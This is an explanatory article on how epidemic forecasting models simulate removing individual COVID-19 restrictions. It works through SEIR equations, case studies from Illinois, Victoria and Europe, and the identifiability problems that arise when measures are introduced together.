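# Simulating the lifting of lockdown restrictions with epidemic forecasting models

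## How a model simulates removing one restriction

An epidemic forecasting model uses equations or a computer simulation to calculate how an infection spreads through a population. During the COVID-19 pandemic, governments closed schools and workplaces, required masks, limited gatherings and ordered people to stay at home. Epidemiologists call these measures non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) because they don't rely on drugs or vaccines. They caused serious social and economic harm, and from the spring of 2020 officials wanted to know which ones they could safely drop. Modellers tried to answer this by taking a model that matched the epidemic so far, removing one restriction, keeping the rest in force and running the model forward.

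### The SEIR model and the reproduction number

Most of these models descend from work that Kermack and McKendrick published in 1927. They are compartmental models, which sort a population of N people into a few states and move them from one state to the next at set rates. In the SEIR model the states are susceptible (S), exposed (E, infected but not yet infectious), infectious (I) and removed (R, meaning recovered, isolated or dead). Berke, Doorley and colleagues (2022), in *Using mobile phone data to estimate dynamic population changes*, a study of Andorra, give the standard equations:

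dS/dt = −βSI/N

dE/dt = βSI/N − σE

dI/dt = σE − γI

dR/dt = γI

The term βSI/N is the number of new infections per day. It grows with the number of infectious people, I, and with the share of the population that can still catch the virus, S/N. The transmission rate, β, is the number of people one infectious person would infect per day if everyone were susceptible. The other two rates, σ and γ, determine how long each stage lasts. On average, an exposed person takes 1/σ days to become infectious, about five for the coronavirus of 2020, and then stays infectious for 1/γ days.

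The reproduction number, R, is the average number of people whom one infected person infects. (From here on, R means this number, not the removed compartment.) An epidemic grows when R is above 1 and shrinks when R is below 1. Someone who infects β people a day for 1/γ days infects β/γ people in all, or 2.1 if β is 0.3 and the infectious period is seven days. This ratio is R excluding immunity, the value R would take if vaccination or past infection protected nobody. Multiplying it by S/N gives R. The value of R at the start of an epidemic, before anyone is immune or careful, is called R0.

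In these equations, most modellers represent a restriction, such as closing schools or offices or requiring masks, only as a reduction in β. To simulate lifting it, they have to decide how much of that reduction to reverse.

### Forecasts, projections and counterfactuals

A forecast predicts what will happen given everything known, including what governments will probably do, whereas a scenario projection estimates what would happen under certain assumptions, for instance that a state drops its mask rule on 1 March and changes nothing else. Howerton and colleagues (2023) make this distinction in *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub*, though they concede that it is not sharp. They also note that forecasts usually reach only a few weeks ahead, because behaviour and new variants become too uncertain after that, while projections can run for months because the modeller makes assumptions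 about both.

A projection can therefore be wrong because its assumptions did not come true, or because the model was wrong even though they did. A large error alone is not enough to determine which happened.

A counterfactual is the course an epidemic would have taken under a policy other than the one followed. *The impact of long-term non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 epidemic dynamics and control* contains a typical one for Santa Clara County, California. The modellers fitted their model up to 17 March 2020, the day the county's shelter-in-place order took effect, and from there ran it once with the order in force and once with it starting a week later. The calculation is the same as for a scenario projection, which becomes a counterfactual once its date has passed if the government followed a different policy.

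### The procedure

Stripped of detail, nearly every simulated lifting follows the same steps.

1. Fit the model to data. The modeller searches for the values of β and the other unknowns that best reproduce the recorded cases, hospital patients or deaths.
2. Choose the date on which the restriction ends.
3. Change one element of the model from that date on.
4. Keep every other element at its fitted or assumed value.
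5. Run the model forward.
6. Run the unchanged model over the same period, and subtract this baseline run from the altered one.

Modellers often estimate the effect of lifting a restriction by comparing the altered run with the recorded epidemic, but this mixes the effect of the policy with the model's own error. Comparing the altered run with a baseline run from the same model lets some of that error cancel. For models that include chance, Kaminsky, Keegan and colleagues (2019) point out in *Perfect Counterfactuals for Epidemic Simulations* that two independent runs also differ by luck, so an epidemic with a control measure can come out larger than one without it, and the range of estimated benefits for an effective measure can include negative values. Their remedy is to build matched pairs of runs that share the same chance events and differ only in the intervention. Giving both runs the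 same random seed is simpler but less effective, because once one run uses an extra random number, every later number is used for a different event.

Step 3 is where models differ most.

### Resetting the transmission rate

The bluntest way to lift restrictions in a model is to put the transmission rate back to where it stood before they began. Illinois offers a well-documented case. The state ordered its residents to stay at home on 21 March 2020 and lifted the order on 30 May. Wong, Weiner and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling COVID-19 dynamics in Illinois under non-pharmaceutical interventions*, used a relative of the SEIR model with more realistic delays, and wrote the reproduction number as a product:

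R(t) = R0 × F(t) × M(t) × S(t)/N

F(t) is a seasonal factor that peaks in January. M(t), the mitigation factor, starts at 1, falls to a lower value in the spring and stays there. The team fitted the model to data on hospital beds, intensive-care beds and deaths up to 17 May, then simulated two scenarios starting on 1 June. M returned to 1 in the full release and regained 30% of its earlier drop in the partial release.

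In the Chicago area, R0 was about 2.3 and R had fallen close to 1 by May, so M was roughly 0.43, ignoring season and immunity. Recovering 30% of the gap between M and 1 would raise M to 0.60 and R to about 1.4. Removing all restrictions would return M to 1 and R to 2.3.

In the simulation, the full release produced a large second wave, with infections, hospital bed use and deaths peaking one after another through July. The partial release, which the team thought perhaps more realistic, produced a later, lower wave. In reality, July was quiet in Illinois. On 5 July the state had 1,395 COVID-19 patients in hospital, about the fewest since daily reports began in April (Nowicki, *Illinois COVID-19 deaths dip to lowest daily number since March*). On 20 July it announced 1,173 new cases and six deaths (Illinois Department of Public Health, *Public Health Officials Announce 1,173 New Confirmed Cases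 of Coronavirus Disease*, 2020). The large second wave came in the autumn, and 5,953 people were in hospital by 18 November (Capitol Fax, *8922 new confirmed and probable cases*, 2020).

M(t) represents all precautionary behaviour that lowers transmission, whether required by law or voluntary, including the stay-at-home order, school closures and individual caution. The full release sets M to 1, which removes all of this overnight and is a far bigger change than repealing one order. Illinois did not do this, so it would be unfair to treat the scenario as a failed forecast. The modellers chose the 30% figure rather than estimating it as the order's share.

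The structure of the model also affected the forecast. That summer, in *Time-dependent heterogeneity leads to transient suppression of the COVID-19 epidemic* (Tkachenko, Maslov and colleagues, 2020), several of the same researchers used a model in which some people have many more contacts than others. Such people tend to catch the virus early and then stop spreading it, so R falls faster than the susceptible share, S/N. The model therefore raises S/N to a power, which they put at between 4 and 5 for the spring of 2020. If a tenth of the population has had the virus, the ordinary model lowers R by 10%, while an exponent of 4 lowers it by 34%. Under a complete relaxation, they now expected virtually no immediate second wave in New York City and a much smaller one in Chicago, but they warned that this protection would fade as people's social lives changed.

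In *Estimating the impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions and vaccination*, Flores-Arguedas, Camacho-Gutiérrez and Saldaña (2021) applied the same kind of reset to past data from Mexico. They fitted their model separately to each month from March to December 2020. To simulate the epidemic without measures, they kept each month's fitted starting point but replaced its transmission rate with the one from March, before the national lockdown. This produced more than 3 million cases by the end of the year, over twice the official count, and at least doubled hospital admissions and deaths.

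That figure is probably too low for a Mexico without restrictions, for two reasons. First, the simulation restarts each month from the real epidemic, so extra infections in April never cause more in May. Second, the team assumed that lockdown both lowered the transmission rate and reduced the number of people the virus could reach. The simulation reverses only the change in transmission rate, so it still includes part of the lockdown's effect.

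### Deleting one measure's effect

To remove one restriction and keep the others, the modeller needs a separate number for its effect, usually a multiplier. If a measure blocks 25% of transmission, it multiplies the transmission rate β by 0.75, and removing the measure means dividing by 0.75. Some modellers express the same effect with a switch. *Addressing the Null Paradox in Epidemic Models* (2024), for example, writes a rate as exp(−b − cA), where A is 1 while the measure is in force and 0 otherwise, and c is the strength of the measure. In causal inference terms, an epidemic model with such a term is already a model for counterfactuals.

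*A framework for counterfactual analysis, strategy evaluation, and control of epidemics* (She, Smith and colleagues, 2024) simulates removing the testing programmes at two American universities, which isolated students who tested positive. It starts from a day-by-day profile of how infectious a person is and calculates how much of that infectiousness isolation cuts off. Purdue University's programme multiplied R0 by 0.742, reducing it from 2.785 to 2.07. The University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign tested everyone twice a week, which multiplied R0 by 0.3885, reducing it to 1.084. To simulate the outbreak without testing, the model scales up the R estimated from the real outbreak, by a factor of about 1.35 for Purdue and 2.6 for Illinois.

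Modelers can derive the multiplier for testing from the biology and the testing schedule, with some generous assumptions, such as that every student who tested positive at Illinois isolated at once. For a school closure or a mask rule, they have to estimate the multiplier from epidemic data, which is difficult when governments introduced several measures within days of each other.

### Altering an input

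In some models β depends on outside data, and the modeller simulates lifting a restriction by changing those data. Berke and colleagues had records from Andorra's only telephone company, covering every mobile subscriber. They made the transmission rate a function of two daily counts, trips within Andorra and entries across its border, and fitted the model to the period from 14 March to 31 May 2020. For the counterfactual, they held both counts at their values on 13 March, when the lockdown began, and kept the fitted parameters. The model then produced 2,941 reported cases by the end of May, compared with the 766 that Andorra recorded.

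The simulated result depends on how the model links its input to the spread of the virus. Berke and colleagues also fitted a version that used trips alone, and over the following ten weeks it predicted cases slightly worse than a version with a constant transmission rate. In the fitted model, trips had almost no effect on transmission. Holding trips fixed in that version would have suggested that staying at home made hardly any difference, but only because the trip data, which came mostly from a period under lockdown, contained little information. The version with both counts did better from the second week on, but its median error still passed 100% by the seventh.

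The input can also be a policy indicator, a series that is 1 on days when a rule is strict and 0 when it is weak. In *Benchmarking Counterfactual Prediction in Epidemic Time Series with Time-Varying Interventions*, Mu, Yan and colleagues (2026) built an agent-based model, which simulates individual people and their contacts, for 158 American counties over the winter of 2020–21. In the model, a strict school policy deletes between 75% and 100% of the contacts in the school network, and a weak one deletes at most 25%. The same ranges apply to workplaces. Flipping the indicator while holding the fitted infection rates fixed gave average effects of about 550 cases per 100,000 people for schools and about 6,000 for workplaces. The size of these effects depends on the deletion ranges, which the modellers assumed and did not estimate from the epidemic.

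### A worked example

Suppose R is 0.9, there are 1,000 new infections a day, and a generation (the time from one person's infection to the infections that person causes) lasts five days. If the restrictions stay, daily infections after n generations are 1,000 × 0.9ⁿ, or about 530 after six generations (thirty days).

Removing a measure that blocks 25% of transmission raises R from 0.9 to 0.9/0.75 = 1.2. After thirty days there are about 2,990 infections a day, roughly 2,460 more than in the baseline. The 25% is an estimate, so the table shows the results if the true effect is ten percentage points lower or higher.

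| Share of transmission the measure blocks | R after removal | Infections a day after 30 days | After 60 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure stays | 0.90 | 530 | 280 |
| 15% | 1.06 | 1,410 | 1,990 |
| 25% | 1.20 | 2,990 | 8,920 |
| 35% | 1.38 | 7,050 | 49,700 |

(The sums ignore growing immunity, which matters little over a month in a large country and more after that.)

The values of R in the 15% and 35% rows differ by a factor of 1.31, so after n generations the outcomes differ by a factor of 1.31ⁿ. That is a fivefold gap after six generations and a twenty-five-fold gap after twelve. An effect estimate with this much uncertainty therefore gives a nearly useless forecast two months out, though it would look respectable in most of social science.

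The starting value of R also matters. If R starts at 0.6 instead of 0.9, the same removal leaves about 260 infections a day after thirty days, with a range of 124 to 619. The top of the range is still five times the bottom, but the difference is too small to noticeably affect hospitals. When R starts near 1, the same uncertainty makes it unclear whether the epidemic will grow. In the example, where R starts at 0.9, removing any measure that blocks more than 10% of transmission pushes R above 1.

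In an early study of Chicago, for example, Wong and colleagues assumed that social distancing would bring R down to 0.9, but the true value was somewhat higher. They correctly predicted that intensive care use would peak around 22 April, but their estimate of the peak's height was wrong by a factor of about three.

Better data would not remove the uncertainty in these forecasts. Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020), in *Predictability*, fitted a simple model with confinement to Spanish figures up to 29 March 2020. The model fitted the data well, but its 95% range for the future included both a flattening curve and continued exponential growth. Only 26% of the fitted parameter sets led to a peak. Spain's epidemic peaked around 18 April, after the country tightened its lockdown on 30 March. When the team repeated the exercise on artificial data with no gaps or noise, the forecasts still diverged.

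### What "everything else" covers

Removing one restriction from a model while keeping the rest fixed assumes that the remaining rules keep their strength and that people obey them as before. It also assumes that the measure's effect does not depend on which other measures are in force, so that closing schools blocks the same share of transmission whether or not offices are open. The season, the virus and the amount of testing are assumed to follow the same course in both runs. She et al. state outright that in their hypothetical outbreak "nothing else changes", including students' behaviour.

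The weak point of this method is that people and governments respond to the epidemic. Someone who reads that hospitals are filling up may stay at home without an order, and *Estimating the effect of self-protection on transmission dynamics*, a study of Germany, notes that governments tighten or loosen their restrictions as the epidemic grows or shrinks. A run in which infections rise tenfold while everyone behaves as before is a legitimate estimate of what would happen if behaviour did not change, but it is a poor guide to what would follow a repeal.

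Nobody can check the answer directly, because once a county lifts its mask rule in March, nobody can observe what would have happened had it kept the rule. Modellers can instead do a policy-conditioned check, in which they run the model with the policy that was actually followed and compare the result with what happened. If a model fails, there is little reason to believe its prediction for the other policy, but passing is weaker evidence than it seems. Mu and colleagues could test this because they used simulated counties, where the outcomes under both policies are available. They used seven statistical and machine-learning methods to predict cases under a changed workplace policy. The method with the smallest error in predicted cases had the largest error in the estimated effect of the policy, mostly because of large errors in a few counties. The method with the best estimate of the effect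 ranked second to last at predicting cases.

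## Schools, masks and movement removed one at a time: Victoria, Australia, in 2020

Victoria, the Australian state whose capital is Melbourne, had very little community transmission by May 2020. Then the virus escaped from quarantine, and by early August the state was recording about 600 new cases a day, almost all of them in Melbourne. The state government added restrictions in three steps:

- Stage 3 covered all of Melbourne from 9 July, and the worst-hit postcodes about a week earlier. It closed pubs and places of worship, allowed people to leave home for only four reasons and was followed by remote learning for most pupils.
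- From 23 July, everyone aged 12 or over had to wear a mask outside the home or pay a fine of A$200.
- Stage 4 began on 2 August with an 8 pm curfew and a five-kilometre travel limit. The closure of non-essential businesses and remote learning for nearly all pupils followed within days.

Cases in Victoria's second wave peaked at the start of August 2020, and the last was on 28 October. In *Understanding how Victoria, Australia gained control of its second COVID-19 wave*, Trauer, Lydeamore and colleagues (2021) modelled the whole wave, then removed schools, masks and movement restrictions from the model one at a time.

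### How the model represents each measure

The SEIR model has 16 age groups and nine health-service areas. The number of infections depends on a contact matrix, a table of how many people of each age a person meets in a day. The team took the matrix from a pre-pandemic British survey and adjusted it to the age distribution of Victoria's population.

The matrix is the sum of contacts at home, at school, at work and elsewhere. The team scaled work contacts and contacts elsewhere using Google's phone-location data, and school contacts using the share of pupils on site. They multiplied home contacts by a constant.

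Masks change the risk of each contact rather than the number of contacts. If a share c of people wear masks and the effect of a mask is e, the model multiplies transmission outside the home by (1 − ce)². The factor is squared because the team assumed that masks make wearers less likely both to infect others and to be infected. The team took c from YouGov surveys and estimated e. The factor for physical distancing has the same form, with its own survey data and effect.

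The team then looked for parameter values that reproduced the daily counts of cases, hospital admissions, intensive-care admissions and deaths. Before fitting, they treated every value between 0 and 60% as equally likely for both the mask effect and the distancing effect. After fitting, the estimate was 45.9% for masks, with a 95% range of 33% to 56%, and 37.4% for distancing, with a range of 7% to 56%. The distancing range is hardly narrower than the one they started with, so they learned a lot about the effect of masks but little about the effect of distancing. The top of the mask range is close to the 60% ceiling, so a higher ceiling might have produced a higher estimate.

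Because of the square, a modest effect per person adds up. With e at 45.9%, the formula gives:

| Share of people wearing masks | Transmission outside the home, compared with no masks | Compared with 90% mask use |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 34% | 1.0 |
| 60% | 53% | 1.5 |
| 43% | 64% | 1.9 |
| 13% | 88% | 2.6 |

### The three counterfactuals

In the first run, schools stayed open from 9 July. The daily peak rose by about 200 cases, or roughly a third. The epidemic otherwise followed much the same course, though the team thought elimination would have taken some weeks longer.

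In the second scenario, the government never required masks, and mask use stayed at 13%, the model's level before the mandate. Victoria then had thousands of simulated cases a day for several months.

The third run returned work, school and other contacts outside the home to normal from 9 July, and lowered mask use to 60%. The result was about as bad as having no mask mandate. With normal movement and 13% mask use, the number of patients needing intensive care far exceeded even the state's expanded capacity.

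In these runs, masks and movement restrictions were both essential, and school closures were nearly optional. Other evidence from Victoria helps show how much to trust each run.

### What identifies the mask effect

The mask estimate depends on timing. Mask use jumped within days of the mandate, and cases stopped rising about a week later. But the stage 4 curfew began only eleven days after the mandate, and changes in transmission took eight or nine days to appear in Melbourne's case counts. The evidence on masks before stage 4 therefore comes from cases reported between about 31 July and 10 August.

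Scott, Saul and colleagues (2021), in *The introduction of a mandatory mask policy*, analysed this window by fitting exponential curves to the case counts, without an epidemic model. Cases had been growing by about 4% a day, and after the mandate took effect they fell by about 2% a day, which corresponds to a drop in R of 22% to 33%. The change in growth is statistically clear, but eleven days of noisy counts are too few to rule out a plateau instead of a decline.

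Movement can't explain the slower growth, because an index of planned trips was at 14% of its normal level before the mask mandate and 13% after it. Growth in infections among health workers, who already wore masks at work, did not change significantly, which one would expect if masks were responsible. But growth also slowed in regional Victoria, where masks were not yet compulsory. This could be because fewer infections were arriving from Melbourne, or because of a general increase in caution unrelated to masks. Unpublished survey data suggested that people were keeping further apart as July went on. Trauer and colleagues also warn that their mask term may partly reflect other changes in behaviour.

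*The impact of three progressively introduced interventions* (Saul, Scott and colleagues, 2022) used data up to mid-September, so it could separate the effects of all three steps. The two figures for R in each row depend on the assumed time between one case and the next.

| Period | Growth in cases per day (exponential rate) | Fall in R from the previous period |
|---|---|---|
| Before stage 3 | +0.133 | |
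| Stage 3 | +0.033 | 19% or 35% |
| Stage 3 with masks | −0.036 | 26% or 39% |
| Stage 4 | −0.069 | 15% or 23% |

Masks have the largest effect of any single step in these figures, which supports the model's ranking. The figures are smaller than the mask effect in the model, where raising mask use from 13% to 90% cuts transmission outside the home by 61%, but R also includes transmission at home. The figures and the model agree if about half of all transmission happened outside the home.

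The same growth rates are harder to reconcile with the model's result of thousands of cases a day. Stage 4 lowered the growth rate by 0.033, exactly the growth that remained under stage 3. If stage 4 had worked equally well without the mandate, cases would have kept rising until about 10 August, to perhaps 800 a day, and then levelled off. The standard errors also allow slow growth or slow decline instead, so this doesn't refute the model's result, but it makes that result look like the pessimistic end of the range.

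One reason for the gap may be the assumption that only 13% of people would have worn masks without the mandate. Scott and colleagues counted masks in newspaper photographs of Melbourne and found that 43 of 101 people were wearing one between 10 and 19 July, before the government had announced the mandate. In a survey on 20 July, 44% of respondents said that they often or always wore one. If 43% of people would have worn masks anyway, the lack of a mandate would have raised transmission outside the home by a factor of 1.9 instead of 2.6. The fitted mask effect would change too, probably upwards, because a smaller increase in mask use would have to explain the same turn in cases. Voluntary mask use would presumably also have risen above 43% if the state had gone from a few hundred cases a day to thousands.

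Fuss, Weizman and Tan (2022), in *Which preventive control measure initiated the "flattening of the curve"*, also credit the mask order, because the daily rise in cases began to shrink sharply five days after it. They conclude that stage 4 was ineffective, but Saul and colleagues found that the decline nearly doubled in speed under stage 4, which they estimate prevented about 3,900 cases. Saul and colleagues' regression is more convincing. Fuss and colleagues looked at the change in the number of cases from one day to the next, which gets smaller as an epidemic shrinks simply because there are fewer cases, so their method can easily miss the effect of a measure that speeds up the decline.

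All of these studies use the same epidemic curve, so their agreement about masks is weaker evidence than it seems. *The Impact of Universal Mask Use on SARS-COV-2 in Victoria, Australia* presents another model of the state but adds no evidence on this point, because its base case assumes that 70% of people wear masks and that masks are 67% effective. Comparing places that adopted the same measures in a different order, as the European studies in the next section do, would give a firmer answer.

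### Why schools mattered so little

The model has no fitted parameter for schools. The effect of reopening them in the model depends on the number of school contacts in the British survey, the susceptibility the team assumed for each age group, and the share of pupils on site. Victoria's epidemic influences this effect only indirectly, through the overall level of transmission. The ranking of masks above schools therefore compares an effect estimated from local data with one determined largely by the team's choice of inputs.

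It would have been difficult to do better with these data. The model assumes that schools went from open to closed on 9 July, when stage 3 began, but they were already on holiday. Years 11 and 12 then returned to their classrooms for about three weeks while most other pupils learned from home.

Those three weeks provide the most useful local evidence. Ryan, Snow and colleagues (2022), in *SARS-CoV-2 infections and public health responses in schools*, examined all 339 occasions up to 18 September on which an infectious person attended a Victorian school or childcare centre. More than half occurred in this period, close to the peak of the epidemic. Two thirds of the 339 led to no known spread beyond one household, and cases linked to schools and childcare made up 8.4% of the state's total. These linked cases were already falling before stage 4 sent the older pupils home.

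This is consistent with schools having a small effect, but the data come from schools that were mostly empty and that closed within about a day of a confirmed case. The effect also seems to depend on which pupils return. When the first case was a child aged five or under, 14% of the incidents became outbreaks, compared with 43% when it was a pupil aged 16 to 18, which was about the same as for adults. Ryan and colleagues caution that such data are a poor basis for causal claims.

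Scott, Palmer and colleagues (2020) reached a similar ranking with a separate model before the second wave. In *Modelling the impact of relaxing COVID-19 control measures*, they simulated individual Victorians and lifted one restriction at a time from 15 May. Opening pubs, allowing large events and ending work from home carried the greatest risks, and opening schools was among the safest options. In their model, pupils always meet the same classmates, whom contact tracers can easily find, so outbreaks stay in clusters. The result held when they made children as susceptible as adults. But many of the contact patterns came from a panel of experts whose estimates varied widely. The two models give similar results for schools mostly because both assume that school contacts contribute little to the wider epidemic.

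In the first of two sensitivity analyses, Trauer and colleagues replaced the British contact survey with a Belgian one, which made almost no difference. This suggests that the choice of country matters little, but the two countries have similar populations, and neither survey describes Melbourne in a pandemic. In the second analysis, they let home contacts rise as people spent more time at home, which increased the estimated effect of distancing and moderately changed the other behavioural estimates.

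Neither analysis varied the survey data on mask use, the 60% ceiling on the mask effect, the squared formula or the importance of school contacts, and these matter more for the ranking. The treatment of home contacts matters too. When the team gave them the same weight as other contacts, the model could reproduce the decline in August and September only with an implausibly large mask effect or a very short incubation period, so they added the constant that reduces home contacts. This is reasonable, since people who live together can infect one another only once, but it makes the mask estimate depend partly on a judgement about households.

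### Why movement could not change alone

To simulate a return to normal movement, the team restored contacts and also lowered mask use to 60%, from above 90% under the mandate. People take their masks off to eat and drink, so mask use in public places could not have stayed above 90% with restaurants and pubs full.

"Everything else held fixed" can therefore mean that the mask rule stays the same or that the share of people wearing masks does. Mask use could have fallen under an unchanged rule, because the rule exempted eating and drinking. An official deciding whether to reopen wants the rule held fixed, and should count the fall in mask use as a consequence of reopening. Estimating how much of the epidemic would have come from movement alone requires holding mask use fixed, which no policy could achieve in a city with open restaurants.

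The run gives the official an answer if 60% is about right, but the team did not derive that figure from data. The choice matters a lot because, by the formula above, the drop from 90% to 60% raises the risk of each contact outside the home by about half, even if nobody makes extra trips. The published runs don't separate the contributions of movement and masks to the uncontrolled epidemic, so we can't tell from them which mattered more.

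The school simulation has a similar problem, because the model applies the mask effect to contacts at school just as it does at work. This in effect puts masks on more than 90% of pupils, although the order exempted children under 12. At that level, masks cut classroom transmission by about two thirds. The estimate of 200 extra cases a day therefore applies to schools that reopen with nearly everyone masked, and reopening primary schools without masks would have been riskier.

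The effect of masks in turn depends on the other restrictions in place, because masks only affect contacts outside the home. Suppose that, without masks, transmission at home contributes 0.4 to R, and other contacts contribute 0.7 under lockdown and 2.0 in normal times. If masks cut transmission outside the home by 60%, they lower R from 1.1 to 0.68 under lockdown, a fall of 38%, and from 2.4 to 1.2 in normal times, a fall of 50%. The percentage reduction estimated for masks from Melbourne's case counts in July 2020 therefore applies to a city under lockdown, and would probably understate the effect of dropping the mask rule after everything else had reopened.

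## Separating the effects of measures introduced together: Europe in spring 2020

Victoria added its restrictions in three steps, at least ten days apart, and the effect of masks was still uncertain. Eleven European governments moved faster, introducing their main measures between 2 and 29 March 2020, often several in the same week. If a country starts two measures on the same day, its epidemic curve can be used to estimate their combined effect but not how much each contributed, which statisticians call an identifiability problem.

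The countries did not all act in the same order, however, so a model that compares them might be able to separate the effects.

### Imperial College's eleven-country model

The best-known attempt came from Imperial College London. Flaxman, Mishra and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating the effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 in Europe*, fitted one model to daily deaths in eleven countries up to 4 May. They used deaths because most countries were testing too few people for case counts to be reliable. The model has three linked equations, which the team gives in *Estimating the number of infections and the impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions* (2020), a technical description of a closely related version:

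deaths on day t = IFR × Σ (infections on day s) × π(t − s)

infections on day t = (S/N) × R(t) × Σ (infections on day s) × g(t − s)

R(t) = R0 × exp(−Σ αₖIₖ(t) − βL(t))

Both sums are over all earlier days s. In the first equation, IFR is the share of infected people who die, and π is the distribution of times from infection to death, which average 23 days. In the second, g is the distribution of times from when a person is infected to when they infect others, which average 6.5 days, and R(t) is what R would be without immunity. In the third, Iₖ is 0 before measure k starts and 1 afterwards, and αₖ is the strength of the measure. For instance, a measure with an α of 0.2 cuts R by 18%.

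The five measures were advice to keep apart, self-isolation of the sick, school closures, bans on public events, and lockdown. The model also has a term for whichever measure came first. Each country has its own R0, but the α values are pooled, meaning they are the same in every country, so data from a country that banned events early help estimate the effect of event bans in all eleven. The exception is β, which lets the effect of the last measure, L, differ between countries. The last measure was lockdown everywhere except Sweden, which never locked down.

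In this model, R can change only on days when a government introduces a measure. If people started staying at home a week before the lockdown, the model can represent the fall in transmission only as the effect of some measure.

Flaxman and colleagues estimated that R fell from about 3.8 to an average of 0.66, a reduction of 82%. They estimated that lockdown alone reduced it by 81% (95% range 75% to 87%), which leaves almost nothing for the other measures. They wrote that the measures came too close together for the model to identify any individual effect except that of lockdown. Taken literally, the estimates mean that lifting only lockdown would have raised R from 0.66 to about 3.5, and that reopening schools under lockdown would have been nearly harmless, though the team did not draw this second conclusion.

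### Two models with the same past

A small example shows why a good fit doesn't solve this problem. Suppose R is 3.5 until a government bans public events and orders a lockdown on the same day, after which R is 0.7. Two models divide the fall differently:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Events ban multiplies R by | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Lockdown multiplies R by | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| R with both in force | 0.7 | 0.7 |
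| R after lifting only the events ban | 0.88 | 1.75 |
| R after lifting only the lockdown | 2.8 | 1.4 |
| R after lifting both | 3.5 | 3.5 |

The models produce the same infections and deaths on every past day, so tests of fit cannot distinguish them. Their forecasts are also the same if both measures are lifted. But if the government lifts only the events ban when there are 1,000 infections a day, model A forecasts about 450 a day after thirty days (six generations of five days), and model B forecasts about 28,700.

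A gap of a few days between the two measures would be of limited help in separating their effects. In the Imperial model, the delay from infection to death has a standard deviation of about nine days, so deaths from infections during a five-day gap are spread over several weeks and mixed with deaths from earlier and later infections. A somewhat different R0 can then offset much of the remaining difference between the models.

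Even a long gap between two measures may not be enough to separate their effects, because the estimates also depend on how the model combines them. *How Robust are the Estimated Effects of Nonpharmaceutical Interventions against COVID-19?* (Sharma, Mindermann and colleagues, 2020) describes an additive alternative to the usual multiplicative model, in which each measure eliminates a fixed share of the original transmission. In its illustration, 25% of transmission comes from schools and universities, 35% from businesses, and 40% from sources that neither closure affects. If R0 is 3, closing schools lowers R to 2.25, and closing businesses a month later lowers it to 1.2. A multiplicative model with factors of 0.75 and 0.53 fits this history equally well. Both models predict that reopening businesses first would return R to 2.25. If schools reopen first, however, R rises to 1.95 in the additive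 model and 1.6 in the multiplicative one. The data in this example can't show which prediction is right, because businesses were never closed while schools were open. Data from a country that closed its businesses first could show this, provided that the effects are similar in both countries.

### The Swedish problem

Sweden was the only one of the eleven countries where R fell below 1 without a lockdown. Soltesz, Gustafsson and colleagues (2020), in *The effect of interventions on COVID-19*, reran Imperial's code to examine this result. The estimated reduction in R from banning public events was 71% in Sweden and below 2% in the other ten countries. The estimates could differ this much because the model's country-specific term, β, applied to the last measure introduced, which in Sweden was the events ban.

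Soltesz and colleagues then changed the list of measures for Sweden. Sweden had banned gatherings of more than 500 people on 12 March and of more than 50 on 29 March, and either date could count as the events ban. It had closed its high schools and universities but not its elementary schools, so it might or might not count as having closed its schools. The researchers tried three combinations of these choices, all of which Imperial had used in different versions of its work. Each time, the model attributed most of the fall in R to the last measure, which was the events ban, the school closure or the advice to keep apart, depending on the combination.

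They suspected that the same thing had happened in the other ten countries, where lockdown came last. They did not dispute that the measures together had reduced transmission, but concluded that nobody could reliably quantify the effect of any single measure, including lockdown, from these data.

Flaxman and five colleagues replied in the same issue of *Nature*. They conceded that they should have been more explicit about the large adjustment for Sweden, and that they could not separate the measures' effects using deaths from a single country. In their data, for example, Britain's lockdown and events ban began on the same day. When they analysed each country separately, the estimated effects of these two measures had a correlation of −0.59, so a larger estimate for one tended to accompany a smaller estimate for the other.

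But they maintained that they could identify the effect of lockdown by combining data from the eleven countries. Their original estimates barely changed when they left out any one country. They also fitted a more flexible model in which every measure, not only the last, could have a different effect in each country. The probability that lockdown was the most effective measure was 100% in this model, 96% when they averaged the separate country results, and 76% in the version without country-specific effects.

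Their last test used artificial epidemics. They kept the real dates of the measures, gave one measure an effect of 59% and the rest about 5%, and added another change in transmission, hidden from the model, at a random time. In twenty simulations for each setting, the fitted model recovered the right effects. This is good evidence that the model doesn't automatically assign the largest effect to lockdown, since it also identified the strong measure when school closure or self-isolation was given that role. It is weaker evidence about the real epidemic, because voluntary caution in March 2020 grew as deaths mounted and governments acted, rather than starting at a random time. Sharma and colleagues warn that a model may attribute the effect of such a hidden factor to whichever measure coincides with it.

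### Replacing the measures with mobility

Chin, Ioannidis and colleagues (2020), in *Effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19*, compared the eleven-country model with another that Imperial had built for the United States. In the American model, R depends on how much people move around, according to Google's phone-location data, and on a random term that changes from week to week. Government measures do not appear in it. Chin and colleagues fitted both to the European deaths and compared R around the day each lockdown began. These are five of the ten countries with a lockdown:

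| Country | Measures model, day before lockdown | Measures model, at lockdown | Mobility model, at lockdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 3.25 | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| United Kingdom | 3.39 | 0.68 | 1.11 |
| Italy | 2.90 | 0.70 | 1.30 |
| Spain | 4.29 | 0.67 | 1.78 |
| Belgium | 4.30 | 0.90 | 4.83 |

The two models look about equally good at fitting the daily deaths, but the mobility model fits better by formal criteria. In that model, R was already below 1 in four of the ten countries when lockdown began, and between 1.0 and 1.3 in another three. Chin and colleagues concluded that the claimed benefits of lockdown "appear grossly exaggerated".

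Their comparison is a real example of two models that fit the same past data, and it seriously weakens the 81% figure. The measures model's average estimate for lockdown also changed with the data, falling from 80% to 73% when they added Greece, the Netherlands and Portugal, and to 64% when they extended the data to 12 July.

The stronger conclusion, that lockdown had little or no benefit in most of these countries, doesn't follow. The value of R on the first day of a lockdown indicates whether infections were already falling. An official considering lifting the order needs to know whether people would have kept their movements that low for the next two months without it, and the mobility model contains nothing about that. Flaxman and colleagues also estimated that all the measures together averted 3.1 million deaths, but Chin and colleagues describe that figure as the effect of lockdown.

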